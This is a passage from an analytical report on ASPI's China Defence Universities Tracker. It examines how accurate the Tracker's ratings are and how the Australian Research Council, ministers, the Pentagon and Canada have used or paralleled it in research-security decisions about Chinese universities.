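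The ratings were still somewhat informative. Of the 29 higher-rated winners, 21 were universities that ASPI classed as civilian, not counting the Seven Sons. In 2019, ASPI had rated 36 such universities high or very high and 44 medium or low. About 58% of the higher-rated civilian universities therefore won at least two contracts, compared with 32% of the lower-rated ones. These shares are approximate because ASPI added 15 universities in 2021, but even if all 15 had joined the higher-rated group, its share would have been 41%. Some of the gap may reflect size, since a large engineering university is likely to have more defence laboratories and to bid for more contracts.

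The Seven Sons together won 114 contracts, and all seven were among the 51 universities. The PLA's leading research supplier in this dataset was the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose institutes won 92 contracts worth $19.8 million, but the Tracker exempts the academy from grading.

These contracts are a narrow measure of military ties. McFaul and colleagues had only public notices, so they could not count classified work, and universities with top-secret credentials probably do more of it. A university that specialises in explosives might never bid for an AI contract. Many of the contracts were also small. Those that went to research institutions and had a published value averaged about $161,000. Winning two of them does not make a university as close to the PLA as Harbin Institute of Technology, so some of the 14 lower ratings may have been reasonable. But a low rating is not evidence that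 a university does no military work.

Repeating the study would be a weaker check on the current ratings. ASPI now includes procurement data in some profiles, and if it counts contracts towards the rating, the rating and the contracts will no longer be independent evidence.

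## How governments and universities have used the Tracker

The Australian Research Council (ARC), a government agency that funds university research, is the best-documented official user of the Tracker. It began checking grant applications against the Tracker in July 2020. Other governments restrict work with many of the same Chinese universities, but that alone does not show that they relied on ASPI.

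### What Joske asked for

In 2019 Joske made ten recommendations to the Australian government, two of which named the Tracker. He wanted research funders such as the Australian Research Council to use it when looking into the foreign military links of the people they fund, and the Department of Home Affairs to use it when screening visa applicants. Under his proposal, the department would by default refuse visas to PLA officers, employees of Chinese arms conglomerates and members of security agencies who wanted to study technology with military uses. It would also scrutinise researchers from universities in the Tracker more closely, but Joske expected the vast majority of Chinese students to be unaffected.

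The ARC took up the first recommendation about eight months later. It is less clear what happened to the second. Laurenceson and Sun (2026), in *Weaving a cocoon to imprison itself*, write that more Chinese scholars and PhD students now seem to face extended security checks, and that some give up and go elsewhere. They draw partly on surveys such as one by UTS (2025), which did not use a random sample and in which 57% of respondents had applied to come as PhD candidates. The delays also do not show whether officials used the Tracker or classified intelligence.

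Joske also called for changes to the Defence Trade Controls Act because he thought it did not control transfers of technology to foreign nationals inside Australia. The government amended its export controls in 2024, but Laurenceson and Sun say it did so to align them with those of its partners in AUKUS, the security pact with Britain and the United States.

He was also concerned about Monash University's partnership with the state-owned aircraft maker COMAC. A parliamentary committee later urged the foreign minister to step in. In its response, the Australian Government (2023) reported that Monash would finish its active projects with COMAC in the first half of that year and planned no more. ASPI had drawn attention to the partnership early, but the government attributed this outcome to talks between Monash and two government departments.

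### The Australian Research Council case

The order of events matters, because several accounts run them together.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | The ARC starts using the Tracker in its checks on grant applications |
| 20 August 2020 | ASPI introduces "Hunting the phoenix", Joske's study of Chinese talent-recruitment schemes |
| 24 August 2020 | The Australian, a national newspaper, names 32 academics |
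| From about 25 August 2020 | The ARC writes to universities about the academics |
| December 2020 | The education minister, Dan Tehan, refuses five grants |
| June 2021 | ARC officials describe the checks to a Senate committee |

The first date comes from *Question on notice no. 307* (2021), a written answer to the Senate from the Australian Research Council (ARC). The newspaper story therefore cannot have prompted the ARC to adopt the Tracker.

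The Australian reported that the 32 academics had joined China's Thousand Talents Plan or registered intellectual property in China. Their fields included orthodontics and sea-ice ecology. The story revealed some undisclosed ties. According to Senator James Paterson's *China and the curse of hire education*, several universities had not known that their employees were in the scheme or had patents in China.

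Pearls and Irritations reports that the ARC's letter linked to the Tracker and described the academics as having connections to Chinese universities that ASPI rated "high risk". Senator Kim Carr tabled a letter from the ARC official concerned, Kathie Dent, that October (Parliament of Australia, 2020). Pearls and Irritations calls ASPI's research the sole basis for the inquiries, but the timing suggests that the newspaper story prompted them and the Tracker supplied a reason to take the story seriously.

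The letters asked universities how they had guarded against security risks and protected intellectual property. Some of the projects had finished as much as five years earlier, according to Times Higher Education's *Funding council ‘not stepping in’ to defend researchers* (2020). The ARC's chief executive, Sue Thomas, told senators that the council had to follow up allegations about past grants as well as current ones. She argued that false claims also needed checking because they damaged researchers and public confidence.

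At the June 2021 hearing, officials explained their wider system of "sensitivity" scans. Times Higher Education's *Australia beefs up research grant security checks* (2021) describes how it works:

1. Before recommending a batch of grants, the ARC looks for the applicants and their institutions in sanctions lists, newspaper articles and the Tracker.
2. It refers possible concerns to the security agencies.
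3. If the agencies uphold a concern, the education minister hears of it before deciding on the grant.

The ARC began using the Tracker in July 2020, but Thomas said it had already collected such information for many years.

The inquiries into the newspaper's allegations found little. Of the 32 academics, 31 had at some point been named on an Australian Research Council (ARC) grant. The ARC's *Question on notice no. 309* (2021) reports that the council had resolved all 31 cases and acted on three issues involving two researchers. The ARC did not say what the issues were, but an official had told the hearing that none of the cases raised national security concerns. Laurenceson (2022) presumed that the three issues concerned conflict-of-interest declarations.

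Of the 31 names on the newspaper's list, 29 came through without any issue, which is a poor result for the list. It is much weaker evidence about the Tracker, because the newspaper chose the names for their ties to a recruitment scheme or Chinese patents. An Australian researcher can also work with a Chinese university on orthodontics, for example, without having anything to do with the weapons laboratories it hosts.

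### Grants that ministers refused

In late 2020 Tehan referred 18 grants to Home Affairs. He eventually approved 13 and refused five on national security grounds. The ARC was already using the Tracker by then, so it may have used it to flag some of the 18. But the security agencies had their own information, and Tehan gave no public explanation for the refusals.

Two of the refused grants were for the Australian National University (ANU), which reviewed them itself. Its vice-chancellor at the time, Brian Schmidt, said in remarks reported by The Canberra Times that one would have failed the university's own checks. He said ANU would have asked for more information about the other but probably passed it, and did not know why it was refused.

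Another minister, Stuart Robert, refused six humanities grants in December 2021. His stated reasons were value for money and the national interest, although these refusals are sometimes added to the total. Only two of the six grants reportedly concerned China. The others covered subjects including theatre, literature and student climate action.

Joint work with China fell steeply in the same funding round. Times Higher Education's *Research on and with China purged as Australian grants announced* (2021) counted 23 successful projects with Chinese partners in the ARC's main grant scheme, down from an average of 57 a year over the previous six years. The ARC replied that its checks were "country agnostic".

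The Tracker is unlikely to explain the fall by itself. Laurenceson puts the average for 2019 to 2021 at 61 a year, and that period probably includes one round that the ARC had already checked against the Tracker. Some researchers may have stopped proposing Chinese partners, which Laurenceson described as self-censorship. It is hard to separate self-censorship from refusals without figures for applications as well as awards.

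Ministers have continued to use the power. Jason Clare stopped 13 grants on security grounds in May 2026, more than twice as many as Tehan had. Laurenceson and Sun report that the share of ARC science and engineering grants involving China has halved since 2019. They attribute part of the decline to unclear rules and heavy paperwork, and note that the grant process includes advice from ASIO, Australia's domestic intelligence agency.

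### Objections and replies

Kim Carr, a Labor senator and former research minister (no relation to Bob Carr), led the criticism of the ARC. He compared its files to McCarthyism and objected that researchers could lose a grant without a chance to answer concerns about them. Campus Morning Mail's *ARC adds “sensitivities” to files on researchers* reports the ARC's reply that universities are the applicants and that they get a hearing. That is correct as procedure, but it is little help to researchers, who must rely on their employer to make the case when their own reputation is at stake. Universities had about a week to respond over the five grants Tehan refused.

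Carr sometimes overstated his case. He wrote in Pearls and Irritations that the ARC had confirmed that 30 of the academics had done nothing wrong. At the hearing, an official had ruled out national security issues in those cases but asked for time to check for other problems.

The Group of Eight, which represents Australia's leading research universities, questioned ASPI's accuracy, and Thomas told senators that universities did not consider ASPI's research a good source. ASPI and Joske apologised to an academic whom ASPI had wrongly connected to the Thousand Talents Plan, so the apology almost certainly concerned "Hunting the phoenix", a study of Chinese schemes to recruit overseas scientists, and not the Tracker. The two publications are easy to confuse because Joske wrote both and the ARC's letter linked to the Tracker while asking about people accused over recruitment. The apology is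 still a reason to check Joske's claims about individuals carefully.

Laurenceson, who directs the Australia-China Relations Institute at UTS, objected to the suspicion the affair cast on people. Nearly all the 32 academics were of Chinese ethnicity. He also quoted ASIO's director-general, Mike Burgess, who said in 2020 that belonging to the Thousand Talents Plan was "not in itself a problem" and in 2021 that ASIO knew of no breaches of the Defence Trade Controls Act.

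Burgess's first statement seriously undermines the newspaper's story. The second is weaker evidence against it, because Joske complained that the Act did not cover transfers to foreign nationals inside Australia. If he was right, useful knowledge could have reached the PLA without anyone breaking that law. Laurenceson answers that an independent review had recently examined whether the Act was fit for purpose.

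There is some evidence that researchers have suffered. Carr told the Senate that staff in a leading Sydney virologist's laboratory had received death and rape threats after a newspaper attacked the virologist's links with China. Laurenceson and Sun (2026) wrote that they had heard of elite researchers, including several ARC Laureate Fellows, leaving for mainland China, Hong Kong and Europe. They give no total, and the Tracker would be only one of many influences on those departures. But any check based on ties to Chinese institutions will flag researchers from China more often, because more of them have studied or worked there.

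ASPI replies with its standing warning that the Tracker is not a blacklist. In 2025 The Strategist described the Tracker's goal as protecting research integrity while "preserving the benefits of international collaboration". Carr pointed out that ASPI also warns against treating an entry as evidence of wrongdoing.

These warnings are a better defence of ASPI than of the ARC. The ARC's use of the Tracker to decide which applications to refer to security agencies is close to what Joske proposed. But the ARC also sent a link to the Tracker to the employers of people a newspaper had just accused. That is much harder to reconcile with ASPI's advice, because it makes a university's rating look like evidence against a person.

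### Use outside Australia

Most of the documented use abroad is by researchers. McFaul and colleagues, for example, used the ratings to classify universities that had won PLA contracts. In Australia, Walker-Munro (2025) cites the Tracker in a UNSW Law Journal article, alongside *Inadvertently Arming China?*, a 2021 report from the British think tank Civitas on how China's military might exploit research at British universities.

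Government lists overlap with the Tracker, as expected when they cover the same defence universities. The Pentagon's Section 1286 list, which names foreign institutions it accuses of problematic activities, had 130 names after an update in July 2026. Frontado (2026) reported in *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China’s top civilian universities* that the additions included Shanghai Jiao Tong and Fudan universities. Shanghai Jiao Tong is among the 61 universities that Joske listed as having SASTIND agreements, but Fudan is not, so the Pentagon evidently did not just copy Joske's list.

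Weeks later the Pentagon ordered 30 American universities to review their foreign partnerships and end any problematic ones within two weeks or risk losing funding. An unnamed official said the universities included Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' foreign partnerships* (2026). A vice president of the American Council on Education objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence, a complaint similar to Carr's in Australia.

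In October 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' China committee, asked the Pentagon to add 58 more universities and 62 laboratories to its list of PLA-linked institutions, according to AsiaOne's *Lawmaker calls for US research funding curbs on more Chinese schools* (2026). The title of the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Calls for Pentagon to Update Its List of PLA-Linked Institutions* (2026) indicates that the request also covered talent-recruitment programmes. Listing laboratories separately would bring the Pentagon's list closer to the Tracker's level of detail.

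Canada's overlap with the Tracker is easier to study because its policy is public. Since 2024, its Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern has included a list of more than 100 research organisations, most of them Chinese. In *Li v Canada* (2023), the Federal Court upheld the refusal of a study permit to a Beihang graduate who wanted to do a doctorate at the University of Waterloo. The visa officer had concluded that Beijing might pressure him into espionage. Beihang is one of the Seven Sons, so checking the Tracker would have led to the same concern about his university. But the court had to decide whether the officer's conclusion about Li himself was reasonable, which a rating for Beihang cannot settle.

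Other measures only resemble Joske's proposals. In May 2020 President Trump suspended entry for some Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that supported military–civil fusion. The government did not publish a list of the organisations, so outsiders cannot compare it with the Tracker. In 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio, citing espionage, announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas. This policy is much broader than Joske's proposal to scrutinise particular institutions.

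The Washington Examiner's *Dozens of American universities maintain partnerships with Chinese military-linked entities* never names ASPI, but it reports that Peking University has four military laboratories, the same number as in the Tracker. It also repeats the claim, found in Joske's report, that Beijing Institute of Technology has won the most defence research prizes and patents. The article may draw on the Tracker or on the same Chinese sources.

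### Rules about institutions and rules about technologies

In August 2026, Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, ended a joint science college between ANU and Shandong University. The same month, she ended a University of Queensland project under a scheme with the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

The decision on the college was largely about the partner. Its students were to spend three years in China and then transfer to Canberra. Schmidt, by then ANU's former vice-chancellor, said the college had no research capability and presented "almost no risk". Sun (2026) reports in Crikey that the assistant education minister, Julian Hill, justified the decision by citing Shandong's recent addition to the Pentagon's list.

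Australia already had its own evidence about Shandong. Joske's 2019 report listed the university's SASTIND agreement and three defence laboratories, and ASPI had also warned of its links to China's nuclear weapons developer. The government might have had secret information too, but its public explanation relied on the American decision. The Nightly's *US Air Force report reveals Australian universities collaborated with Beijing* quotes Carolyn Evans, the chair of Universities Australia, as saying that Australia should not "outsource our foreign policy to the United States". She accepted that Wong would have information universities lacked.

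The Queensland project seems to have raised a concern about technology. Its researchers hoped to develop pain relief from the toxins of the giant Australian stinging tree, and the reported fear was that someone could turn the work into a weapon. The university replied that the proteins were not on Australia's list of controlled goods. ASPI does not rate the academy's institutes, so the decision in this case cannot have been based on a risk rating.

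Rules that restrict work with particular institutions are simple to apply but also block harmless work, such as undergraduate teaching. Rules that restrict particular technologies avoid that problem, but many technologies have both civilian and military uses. Chris Cook, a former dean of engineering at the University of Wollongong, told Sun about a cancelled PhD project that would have used drones and AI to fight bushfires. He thought such technologies were too generic to restrict sensibly.

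Technology rules can also be looser than critics expect. Australia's export controls exempt fundamental research, meaning work intended for publication. Laurenceson and Sun cite a Defence Department training document that gives research on new composite materials as an example, even though the materials might be used in lightweight armour. Because the exemption depends on the kind of research, it could cover a project with one of the Seven Sons, although other laws might stop it.

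Some policies combine the two approaches. Under its 2024 policy, Canada refuses federal grants only if the project would advance a listed sensitive technology and one of its researchers has ties to a listed organisation. In its 2024 recommendation on research security, the European Union names no countries and asks universities to weigh both the partner and the field.

In 2019, Joske gave universities more specific advice: avoid working with a Chinese institution on technologies that are among its designated defence research areas. Under that rule, a foreign university could still teach history with Harbin Institute of Technology but would avoid working with it on some engineering. The rule would have allowed much of the work that a ban on whole institutions stops. It would be harder to apply now that SASTIND caps the number of areas, because a shorter list is a poorer guide to what a large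 defence university works on.
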